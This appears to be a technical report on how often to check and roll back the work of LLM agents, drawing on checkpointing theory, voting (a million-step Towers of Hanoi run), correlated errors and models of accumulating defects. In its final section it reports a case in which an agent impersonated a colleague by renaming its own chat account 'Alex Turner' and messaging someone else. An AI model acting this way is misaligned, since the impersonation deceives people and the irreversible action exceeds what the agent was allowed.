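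*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) also accounts for restart time and the chance of another crash during the restart. Restarting increases the time lost to each crash but doesn't change the best interval. If a save takes 5 minutes and crashes come once a day, Young's rule gives an interval of 120 minutes and Daly's gives 117. If crashes come every 15 minutes, the rules give 12 and 9 minutes, and the simpler model no longer predicts the running time. Most machines crash far less often than that, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports that engineers have used Young's interval for fifty years.

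### Saves that preserve an error

Young assumed that someone notices a failure at about the time it occurs. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, explain that the formula was designed for "fail-stop" errors, such as crashes. A *silent error* corrupts the data but lets the program continue, so nobody notices it until the program behaves oddly. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) gives two examples: cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory, or the processor's arithmetic unit returns a wrong result.

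If the program saves its state after a silent error, the save contains the error. Suppose an error occurs at minute 30, the program saves at minute 40, and someone notices the problem at minute 50. Returning to the latest save restores the corrupted data. If that save overwrote the previous one, no good save is left and the program has to start again.

Keeping several old saves helps only if an error is found before the last good save is deleted. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated this risk for a ten-day job on a machine that has 100,000 components and keeps its last three saves. The machine has an error every 8.8 hours and detects it after 17.5 minutes on average. If a save takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of having no good save left at some point is 1 in 2,617.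 If a save takes 1 minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the risk rises to about one in two. The risk is higher with faster saves because the three saves cover a much shorter period. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 with one-minute saves would require an interval of about 111 minutes, which raises the overhead from under 10% to 15%.

Even with plenty of old saves, someone has to work out which are good. Aupy and colleagues therefore also analysed a system that runs a check immediately before saving. If the check misses nothing, the latest save is always good. In this report, *checkpoint* means only a saved state that has passed a check, although supercomputer engineers use the word for any save.

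The check changes the best interval in two ways. Its cost V adds to the cost of saving, and an error now costs a whole interval instead of half, because the program keeps working until the next check. The overhead is (V + C)/T + T/M, so the best interval is

T = √((V + C) × M)

If Young's machine had silent errors as often as it crashed, and a check took 15 seconds, the best interval would still be 21 minutes, but the overhead would double to 4.8%. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) extends the formula to machines with both crashes and silent errors.

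### The best interval for an agent

A wrong step by an agent is usually more like a silent error than a crash, because the agent can carry on. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best checking interval for this case. Let e be the chance that a step is wrong when everything before it was right. Let c be the cost of a check, measured in steps, so a check with c = 2 costs as much as two steps. (In the earlier formula for self-checking agents, c was the catch rate.)

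The agent works for k steps, and then a perfect check examines the result. If any step was wrong, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and redoes all k steps. Each attempt costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. A task of n steps contains n/k such segments, so its expected cost is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)^(−k)

When e is small, the cost per step is roughly 1 + c/k + ek. The second term is the cost of checking and the third is the cost of redoing work. They are equal when

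k = √(c/e)

This is Young's rule without the 2, because the agent loses the whole segment. The exact optimum is a little lower:

k = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c) / 2, where β = −ln(1 − e)

With e = 0.049 and c = 1, the square root gives 4.5 and the exact formula gives 4.0. The table shows the expected work for a 16-step task at this error rate, measured in steps.

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 4 steps | Check costs 16 steps |
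|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

If a check takes as much work as one step, checking every two or every eight steps takes only about 10% more total work than checking every four, so a rough estimate of e is good enough to choose the interval.

Checking along the way matters much more on long tasks. If the same agent did a 100-step task with one check at the end, fewer than 1% of attempts would pass, and it would take about 15,000 steps on average to succeed. With a check every four steps and rollback after each failed check, it would take about 153. The expected number of steps then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

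The square-root rule applies only when each check has a fixed overhead. If the effort of checking is proportional to the number of steps examined, as it might be for a reviewer who reads every change, checking less often saves nothing, so the agent's work should be checked after every step. Many real checks probably have both a fixed part and a proportional part. A test suite takes time to start however little has changed, and a reviewer has to recall what the project is about before reading any changes.

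### The test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. In each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. They estimated e = 0.049 from one set of chains and set their predictions before running new chains.

They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. The intervals that required the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. With a check every four steps, each counted as one step of work, the predicted total was 24.4 and the measured total was 24.2. The match for checks counted as 16 steps is weaker evidence for the formula, because the formula predicts nearly the same total for intervals of 8 and 16 steps.

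In a second test, the researchers compared several policies on 100 new chains each, including no checking, repeated sampling, checking every step and rolling back. The goal was to keep failures to 10% using the fewest steps, with each check counted as 0.874 steps. Using only the earlier data, their rule chose rollback with a check every four steps, which used the fewest steps of any policy that met the goal. It used 25.2 steps per chain, as predicted, and failed on 1 chain in 100. In a separate set of 100 chains without checks, 49 failed. The formula assumes a perfect check and unlimited retries, which would leave no failures, so the one failure must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps a limit on retries.

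The check in these tests was much better than most agents could have. A program combined the constants of a whole segment into a single multiplication and addition, and calculated the right answer directly. Anyone with such a program wouldn't need the model. The cost of 0.874 came from GPT-6 Astra's own yes-or-no check, so the second test combined the cost of the model's check with the accuracy of the program's.

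The formula also assumes that e is the same everywhere, but GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one state of a chain to another. This matters because rollback works only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a model always gets one particular step in 20 wrong and every other step right. Its average error rate is 5%, close to the rate in the test, but it would roll back forever at that step.

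Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker result for varying error rates. If the chance of an error always stays between two limits, even after a rollback, the expected amount of work lies between the formula's values at those limits. If error rates stay between 2% and 10%, and a check that takes as much work as one step runs every four steps, a 16-step task would take the equivalent of 22 to 30 steps on average.

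A rollback that restores only the files leaves the failed attempt in the transcript. The agent might learn from the rejection, but the planted-error experiments suggest that some models would make more mistakes if it stays there. A developer who wants a retry to resemble a fresh attempt should roll back the transcript too.

### Asking an imperfect checker more than once

Zhao and colleagues also consider a checker that makes mistakes. Suppose it approves a share m of wrong steps (its miss rate) and rejects a share f of right ones (its false-alarm rate). After each step, the agent asks the checker t times. It keeps the step only if every answer is an approval, and otherwise tries again. If the answers are independent, the odds that an accepted step is wrong are

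e/(1 − e) × (m/(1 − f))^t

On average, the checks on Terminal-Bench missed 39% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of right ones. If a checker had the same rates for single steps, each extra question a step passed would multiply the odds that the step was wrong by 0.39/0.90, or 0.43. The table uses these rates with e = 0.049. Its last column assumes instead that the checker always misses the same 39% of errors and always catches the others, while its false alarms remain random.

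| Times asked | Attempts per accepted step, independent answers | Accepted steps that are wrong, independent answers | Accepted steps that are wrong, same errors always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.08% | 3.3% |

If the checker's answers are independent, asking it five times instead of once raises the chance that 100 accepted steps are all correct from 11% to 92%. If the checker always misses the same errors, asking five times lowers that chance to about 4%. This happens because the extra questions cause more false alarms, which throw away good steps, while the errors it can't detect always pass.

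Real checkers probably fall between these extremes. A model that misreads a specification once may misread it every time, because it is given the same specification and the same work. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's checking mistakes depended on the answer it was checking, and that it treated its natural errors differently from planted ones. Their more general formula therefore gives each wrong answer its own chance v of being approved, and replaces m^t with the average of v^t over all wrong answers. This average may fall slowly or not at all as t grows.

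Adding a different check can help more than repeating the first. In one of the paper's calculations, an agent with a 5% error rate has an imperfect check that takes as much work as 0.2 steps and a perfect one that takes as much as 2. Using only the perfect check, about every five steps, brings the total work to 1.81 steps per step of the task. Running the imperfect check twice after every step brings it to 1.63, but leaves up to a 5% chance that the 1,020-step task contains an error. Running the imperfect check once after every step and the perfect check every 51 steps brings it to 1.41 and leaves no errors. The imperfect check in this example misses only 1% of errors, so the saving would be smaller with checks like those on Terminal-Bench.

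### When should a person check?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the same trade-off with people as the checkers. They first watched eight people review the work of three existing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, on five tasks each. People usually looked at the final result and, if it seemed wrong, read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from there. Some errors were easy to miss in the log. In one travel task, the agent listed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected.

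Redoing only the steps after the first error saves work compared with repeating the whole segment, but it requires finding that error. An agent that saves its state after every step could find it automatically. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which checks a save halfway back and then searches whichever half contains the first error.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses confirmation points to minimise the total time spent confirming, diagnosing and redoing work. Each step can have its own accuracy and duration, so the model can place confirmations closer together where the agent is less reliable.

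They then tested the model's schedule on 48 people supervising a simulated agent. The tasks were online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. They had 8 to 16 steps, with assumed per-step accuracies of 87.5% to 93%. Each person did each kind of task both with the model's confirmation points and with a single confirmation at the end.

The intermediate confirmations reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. For errors in the middle of a task it fell by about 2%, and for late errors it rose by 4.5%. Confirmations were also 38% faster on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

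The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and the time comparison appears to include only runs that contained one. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra confirmations could only slow those down. Other runs would have several errors, which might make early confirmation more valuable. The average saving in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.5%.

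The model also assumes that once a person approves a step, all the earlier steps are correct, but participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. In two of these, it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the problem began.

Rollback is also impossible for some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

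### What an imperfect check lets through

Zhao and colleagues' formula assumes that checks miss nothing, so its best interval depends on the error rate and the resources each check uses, but not on the miss rate. With an imperfect check, the agent will sometimes save a defective state as a checkpoint. Later rollbacks then return to work that already contains the defect, just as a supercomputer can restore a corrupted save. Using the formula's best interval does not limit how many such defects accumulate.

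A team that minimises only the number of steps can end up choosing a worse check. Suppose a check takes one step and the agent runs it after every four steps of a 16-step task. With a perfect check and e = 0.049, the expected total is about 24 steps. With a check that approves everything, the total is 20 steps because the agent never redoes any work, but every error that the agent doesn't correct itself remains. To keep the number of remaining defects bounded, a team has to consider the miss rate when choosing both the check and the interval.

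## Voting at every step: a million moves without an error

An agent can also catch errors without a separate checker by doing each step several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this for 1,048,575 steps in a row, and every answer they accepted was right (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

### The 20-disk puzzle

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2^D − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,048,575 for 20. When earlier researchers asked leading models for the whole solution at once, the models rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

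Each step was one move and went to a fresh model call, which received the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with its move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call. No call saw earlier replies, so self-conditioning could not occur.

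The software collected at least three answers per step and accepted the first one that led every other answer by k votes. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, because a model whose reasoning went wrong tended to repeat itself. The format rule also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it checked some of the content too.

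The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. It got 0.22% of steps wrong in a preliminary test. From this, Meyerson and colleagues calculated that requiring a lead of three votes (k = 3) would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run, at a projected cost of $3,500. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% of steps wrong in the same test, so it would have needed a lead of 12 votes and cost about $71,000.

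### Why a lead of three votes was enough

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. This is the worst case, because a wrong answer is less likely to win when the wrong votes are split among several answers.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and its chance of winning is

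1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. Once an answer leads by three votes, the odds that it is right are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The table shows the formula's results for 1,048,575 steps, at p = 0.99 and at GPT-4.1 mini's 0.9978.

| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong decisions, p = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run | Expected wrong decisions, p = 0.9978 | Chance of a perfect run |
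|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | About 0 | 2,307 | About 0 |
| 2 | 107 | About 0 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.00002 | Over 99.99% |

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99, so a task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of a perfect run. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For n steps and a small chance δ of any error, it is about

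k = ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

A 99% chance of finishing a billion steps without an error would require a lead of six, only two more than for a million steps. Reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) answers on average, which is only slightly more than k when p is close to 1.

This works only if the steps are small. If each call made 1,000 moves at p = 0.99, only one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and the software would need a huge number of calls to collect a few matching correct answers.

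### Steps that most votes get wrong

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. If p is below 0.5 at some step and the wrong votes agree, more voting makes the right answer less likely to win. At p = 0.4, it wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and 1.7% when it is ten. A single step like this in the million-move run would have cut the chance of finishing without an error from 99% to 23%, without noticeably changing the average error rate. Voting also has no rollback, so a wrong answer that wins stays in the work.

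*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which a vote is more likely to be wrong than right, so that share has to be zero for a perfect run.

The Hanoi run had no such step, but step 10,241 came fairly close, taking 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, and the software counted these as separate answers, which split the wrong votes. Across the run, the first two votes were both wrong at more steps than would be expected with a uniform error rate. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed many of these cases.

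*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to win, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with n = 14, none with n = 15 and 96% with n = 16, so length was not the main problem. At a few positions, it gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Its usual mistake at the hardest positions was to drop or add a checker when copying a long row of identical ones.

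Pushkin and Abbé left out the rule for discarding suspicious answers, and they doubt it would catch errors the model makes consistently. But the Hanoi format rule counted the disks. A similar rule that counted the checkers would have rejected any position with the wrong number, and might have made voting work much better here.

Their own remedy was to change the model's starting point. When the votes on a step disagreed, they asked the model for the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the position one move earlier, then voted on the disputed step using the moves these sequences gave for it. On its hardest step with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. With this voting method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with n = 13 but used almost five times as many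 tokens as with ordinary voting.

The method still needs some disagreement among the votes to trigger it. With 17 initial votes, GPT-5.2 often gave 17 identical wrong answers, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number to 70.

### Less regular work

Three features of the Hanoi task made it especially suitable for voting. The researchers knew in advance how to divide it into steps, each step had one correct answer, and a short list of disks contained everything the next call needed. An agent repairing a large program usually has none of these advantages. It has to work out the steps as it goes, two good repairs may look different, and a summary of the program may leave out a detail that matters later.

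Meyerson and colleagues relaxed the first condition in a small test on multiplication, where each problem still had a single correct answer. Agents proposed ways to split each problem and voted on both the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) applied voting to invoices, customer support tickets and contracts. Correct answers in such work can be worded differently, so their software groups answers with similar meanings before counting votes. They report that the error rate per action fell from 5% with one agent to 0.11% with five and 0.00034% with up to 13.

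These figures look more like calculations than measurements. Five independent votes with a 5% error rate would produce a wrong majority 0.12% of the time, and 0.00034% is exactly the "Six Sigma" target of 3.4 defects per million. The paper also gives a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. With that correlation, the paper's own formula implies that up to 0.4% of actions could go wrong however many agents voted, more than a thousand times the reported rate. The results are therefore weak evidence that voting works this well in office tasks.

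### Do different votes contain different errors?

GPT-4.1 mini's errors on the Hanoi puzzle were mostly random. When the researchers ran it twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, no step had an error in both runs. On other tasks, models' answers vary much less between runs. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of people, so repeating the question could correct very few errors.

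Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If n voters have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent voters. This gives 3.5 for the ten judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.21, or 4.8.

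A vote can even be less accurate than one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably also lowered the majority's accuracy. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

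### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models, hoping that separately written programs would rarely fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that their failures were not independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that this should be expected because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

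For example, suppose a program fails on 1% of inputs on average. If every input is equally hard, two independently written programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If a tenth of the inputs each have a 10% chance of causing a failure and the rest never do, the programs fail together on 0.1%, ten times as many. Littlewood and Miller later showed that programs developed by different methods can share fewer failures, and may even share fewer than they would if their failures were independent, provided each method is strong where the other is weak.

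Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, repeated this kind of study with programs that 14 language models wrote in four programming languages for three small mathematical problems. For comparison, they used thousands of programs that people had submitted to a programming competition site before such models existed. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed on the same input.

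The next table shows results for two of the problems, after the researchers removed the least reliable programs until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. The last column is the chance that the second program fails on an input on which the first one failed, calculated as 1 divided by the reduction in failures.

| Problem and average failure rate | Pair | Reduction in failures | Chance that the second also fails |
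|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | Two human programs | 168 times | 0.60% |
| | Two AI programs | 3,345 times | 0.03% |
| | One of each | 6,342 times | 0.016% |
| | If failures were independent | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | Two human programs | 212 times | 0.47% |
| | Two AI programs | 119 times | 0.84% |
| | One of each | 407 times | 0.25% |
| | If failures were independent | 100,000 times | 0.001% |

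When one AI program failed on a Factovisors input, a second was about 840 times as likely to fail on it as it would have been if failures were independent. Redundancy still reduced failures a lot, and mixed pairs did best on both problems. However, most of the programs left at these failure rates had no known faults, so a few faulty ones determine the figures. Almeida and colleagues advise caution about results at such extremes.

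Gains were much smaller without this selection. Among all usable AI programs generated at the highest temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), a second program reduced failures by a factor of 3.5 on 3n+1 and 4.7 on Factovisors, which means it failed on 28% and 21% of the inputs where the first had failed. Higher temperatures produced more varied programs but fewer usable ones.

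On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, a second AI program failed on 87% of the inputs where the first had failed, reducing failures by a factor of only about 1.15. The researchers suspect that the models misunderstood the required output format. Changing the temperature made little difference, much as repeated attempts did not help when agents misread the demand figure in the factory simulations.

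Writing the two programs in different languages often reduced the overlap in their failures. For 3n+1, at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java reduced failures by a factor of about 44,000, compared with 4,790 for AI pairs chosen regardless of language. The C++ and Java factor is more than twice what independent failures would give, so these programs tended to fail on different inputs.

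These reductions are larger than an agent could expect from comparing two answers, because the study counts a pair as successful whenever either program is right. That suits a safety system where either program can trigger a shutdown, but an agent with two different answers still needs a third answer or a separate check to decide which to use.

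## How many defects remain under different checking schedules

Tests, reviews and votes all miss some defects, so the number left in a finished run depends on how often checks happen and how much they miss. The 1,000-step example below shows how much each factor matters. Its inputs are illustrative, but measurements suggest their rough size.

Suppose each step adds e = 0.01 defects on average. Measured error rates per step range from about 0.01% for GPT-5 adding numbers to 4.9% for GPT-6 Astra in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test, with a rate of 3% for the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study. Suppose also that each check finds and repairs a share c = 0.6 of the defects present. This value of c is optimistic, because the agents Luo and colleagues studied detected 61% of their wrong solutions but repaired only half of those, so their c would be about 0.3.

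Without checks, the run ends with 10 defects. A single check at the end leaves 4.

### Checking every k steps

Let H be the number of hidden defects just after a check. Over the next k steps, ek new ones join them, and the next check leaves a share 1 − c of the total. The stock stops changing when

H = (1 − c)(H + ek)

which gives

H = ek(1 − c)/c

This is the earlier e/d formula adapted to checks at fixed intervals. At k = 50, the average number of hidden defects is 0.33 just after a check and 0.83 just before the next. The average settles into this cycle within about five checks, so a run of 100,000 steps would end with no more hidden defects on average than one of 1,000. If defects occur independently, an average of 0.33 means a 72% chance that the finished work contains none.

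To keep the stock at or below a limit R, the interval must satisfy

k ≤ Rc/(e(1 − c))

For R = 0.1, that means a check at least every 15 steps, or every 4 steps at c = 0.3. The interval that minimises total work depends instead on how much work each check takes, so it may be too long to meet this limit.

In this model, four checks in a row at the end would leave 10 × 0.4⁴ = 0.26 defects. Twenty checks spread through the run would leave more, because the newest defects go through only one of the spaced checks. But this assumes that a defect is as easy to find at the end as when it entered, that each check has a 60% chance of catching a defect that earlier checks missed, and that defects do no harm in the meantime.

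Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether old defects are harder to find. One agent extracted figures from company filings, and three others in sequence did calculations, wrote a report and reviewed it. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the extracted figures. GPT-4o, judging only by plausibility, flagged 72% of them at extraction but 51% in the final report. A program that compared numbers with the source data flagged 92% at extraction and 67% in the final report. A growth rate calculated from a wrong cost figure is harder to check against a filing than the cost figure itself.

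In another test, 16.2% of the planted errors survived when a program checked the work after every handoff, compared with 58.4% when it checked only the final report. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checking, because no agent remained to correct the errors flagged by the final check.

### Defects that no check can find

Singh and Pawar's results also show that repeated checks can add little. The check after the first handoff caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently of one another, together they would have caught about 89%.

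Suppose 20% of defects are invisible to every check, and each check removes 60% of the others. After n steps, the number left is about

0.2en + 0.8ek(1 − c)/c

The 1,000-step run with checks every 50 steps ends with an expected 2.27 defects, 2 of which are invisible to the checks. Checking after every step would still leave those 2, and a 10,000-step run would end with at least 20. The invisible defects alone exceed the limit of 0.1 after 50 steps.

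A measured catch rate doesn't show whether a check misses defects at random or always misses the same ones. With a catch rate of c = 0.6, one final check leaves 4 defects in either case. Twenty checks leave 0.33 if the misses are random, but still leave 4 if they are always the same. A team can find out which is true by repeating the check on work with known defects and counting how many of the missed defects it catches the second time.

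### Checks that add defects

Repairs can damage correct work. If each check adds g defects on average, the stock just after a check becomes

H = (ek(1 − c) + g)/c

Suppose one check in twenty adds a defect, so g = 0.05. The stock at k = 50 then rises from 0.33 to 0.42. Checking after every step leaves a stock of 0.09, nearly all of it caused by the checks, because the stock can't fall below g/c. Meeting the limit of 0.1 now requires a check every 2 steps instead of every 15. If g is 0.06 or more, no schedule can meet the limit.

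Models that revise their own answers can do much more damage than this. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* reports that one form of repeated self-refinement spoiled 14.0% of correct answers and fixed only 8.8% of wrong ones. The paper's own method spoiled 4.5% and fixed 38.6%, but even at those rates, revision spoils more answers than it fixes if more than 90% were right to begin with. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that over repeated rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but recognised fewer of their right ones, and spoiled more answers than they fixed.

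Invisible defects make this worse. If 20% of the damage from checks is also invisible, each check adds 0.01 defects that no later check can remove. Checking after every step would then leave 12 defects, more than not checking at all. With these inputs, the best interval is about 43 steps, which leaves 2.5 defects.

### Defects that cause other defects

Suppose each hidden defect causes r new ones per step. Over k steps, one defect becomes (1 + r)^k defects, counting the original, and the check leaves a share 1 − c of them. The stock stays bounded only if each defect leaves less than one behind on average:

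(1 − c)(1 + r)^k < 1

With r = 0.01 and c = 0.6, this requires a check at least every 92 steps. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects more than one other.

The next table shows the expected number of defects remaining after 1,000 steps. Every row except the first includes a check at the end. Each of the last three columns adds one complication to the basic model.

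| Checks | Basic model | 20% invisible | Each check adds 0.05 | Each defect causes 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 21,000 |
| Once, at the end | 4 | 5.2 | 4.05 | 8,400 |
| Every 200 steps | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 280 |
| Every 100 steps | 0.67 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.07 | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Every step | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

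The largest numbers are unrealistic, because a real run would fail visibly long before it had thousands of defects. But the table shows how sharp the limit is. Doubling the interval between checks from 50 to 100 steps doubles the final number of defects in the basic model and multiplies it by 13 if defects cause more defects.

Coding agents copy existing defects. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when similar code elsewhere was insecure. When asked to review their vulnerable code, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time.

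If each vulnerability raised the chance of another by 35 percentage points whenever the agent wrote similar code, and it wrote such code once every 35 steps, r would be 0.01. The true effect of a bad example is probably smaller, because the comparison repositories contained good examples that may have helped. In a separate test on web applications, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code.

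In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents do the same maintenance task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from code the agent had changed in earlier tasks. When the agent's code already failed earlier tests, the agent solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often. If a task takes 50 steps and the failures come from a single defect, this suggests an r of about 0.0015, which would allow around 600 steps between checks.

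Agents also rarely repaired these inherited failures. Only 1.9% of tasks that started from failing code ended with all the tests passing. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task was not already solved, the agents had no measurable disadvantage. Keeping old tests passing might therefore prevent much of this spread, although these agents couldn't run the tests because the researchers hid them.

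Defects can also spread between agents working at the same time. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) models how a fault passes between unfinished code changes that edit the same file. In 13 repositories, which contained 42.5% of the 33,105 agent-written changes studied, a fault would keep spreading if it had a 5% chance of passing between each such pair of changes. Russo did not measure how often faults actually pass between changes.

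### When a check stops working unnoticed

A check's catch rate, c, can fall during a run, for example from 0.6 to 0.12 if a testing tool partly breaks. With checks every 50 steps, the average number of defects left after each check then climbs from 0.33 towards 3.7. At first, each check finds fewer defects, 0.1 on average instead of 0.5, which could look like an improvement.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, studied how to choose checks in this situation. In their model, each agent receives a piece of work from another, and a check can catch an inherited error but not one made in the same step. In the notation used here, the share of wrong pieces settles at

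e/(e + c − ec)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.6, this is 1.66%. The periodic model gives almost the same figure, 0.0167 defects, just before a check when k = 1. Its figure is slightly higher because it allows several defects in one piece, while in Anand and Singh's model a piece is either right or wrong. Even with perfect checks, a share e of pieces is wrong, because the newest errors have not yet been checked.

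At each step, a controller can skip checking, run a basic test, ask a reviewer, or run a robust check. The reviewer takes twice the resources of the basic test, and the robust check takes about four times as much. The basic test's catch rate falls by 80% when a shared tool degrades. The controller can't observe the degradation directly, but it receives a warning in 90% of degraded steps and 2% of healthy ones. With these numbers, it should use the basic test when it estimates the chance of degradation is below about 35%, and the robust check otherwise.

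In simulations, this policy left 13.7% of pieces wrong, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks using the same total resources. In both cases, 8 percentage points were new errors that no check could catch, so the policy cut the remaining inherited errors by 44%. It had no advantage when the warnings were uninformative or when the test that used fewer resources was still the best choice after degrading.

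The gain would probably be smaller for the 1,000-step agent. Anand and Singh assumed that 35% of incoming work was wrong. When they assumed 10%, the improvement fell from 4.5 points to 1.3. They also chose the costs and catch rates by hand, and their controller ignores how a check affects later steps. Still, the simulations show why it can be worth monitoring the checks, for example by planting defects.

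### Steps that cannot be undone

The periodic model assumes that a later check can still repair a defect. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which that assumption failed. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then waited 81 turns for an answer. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account name or unsent the message.

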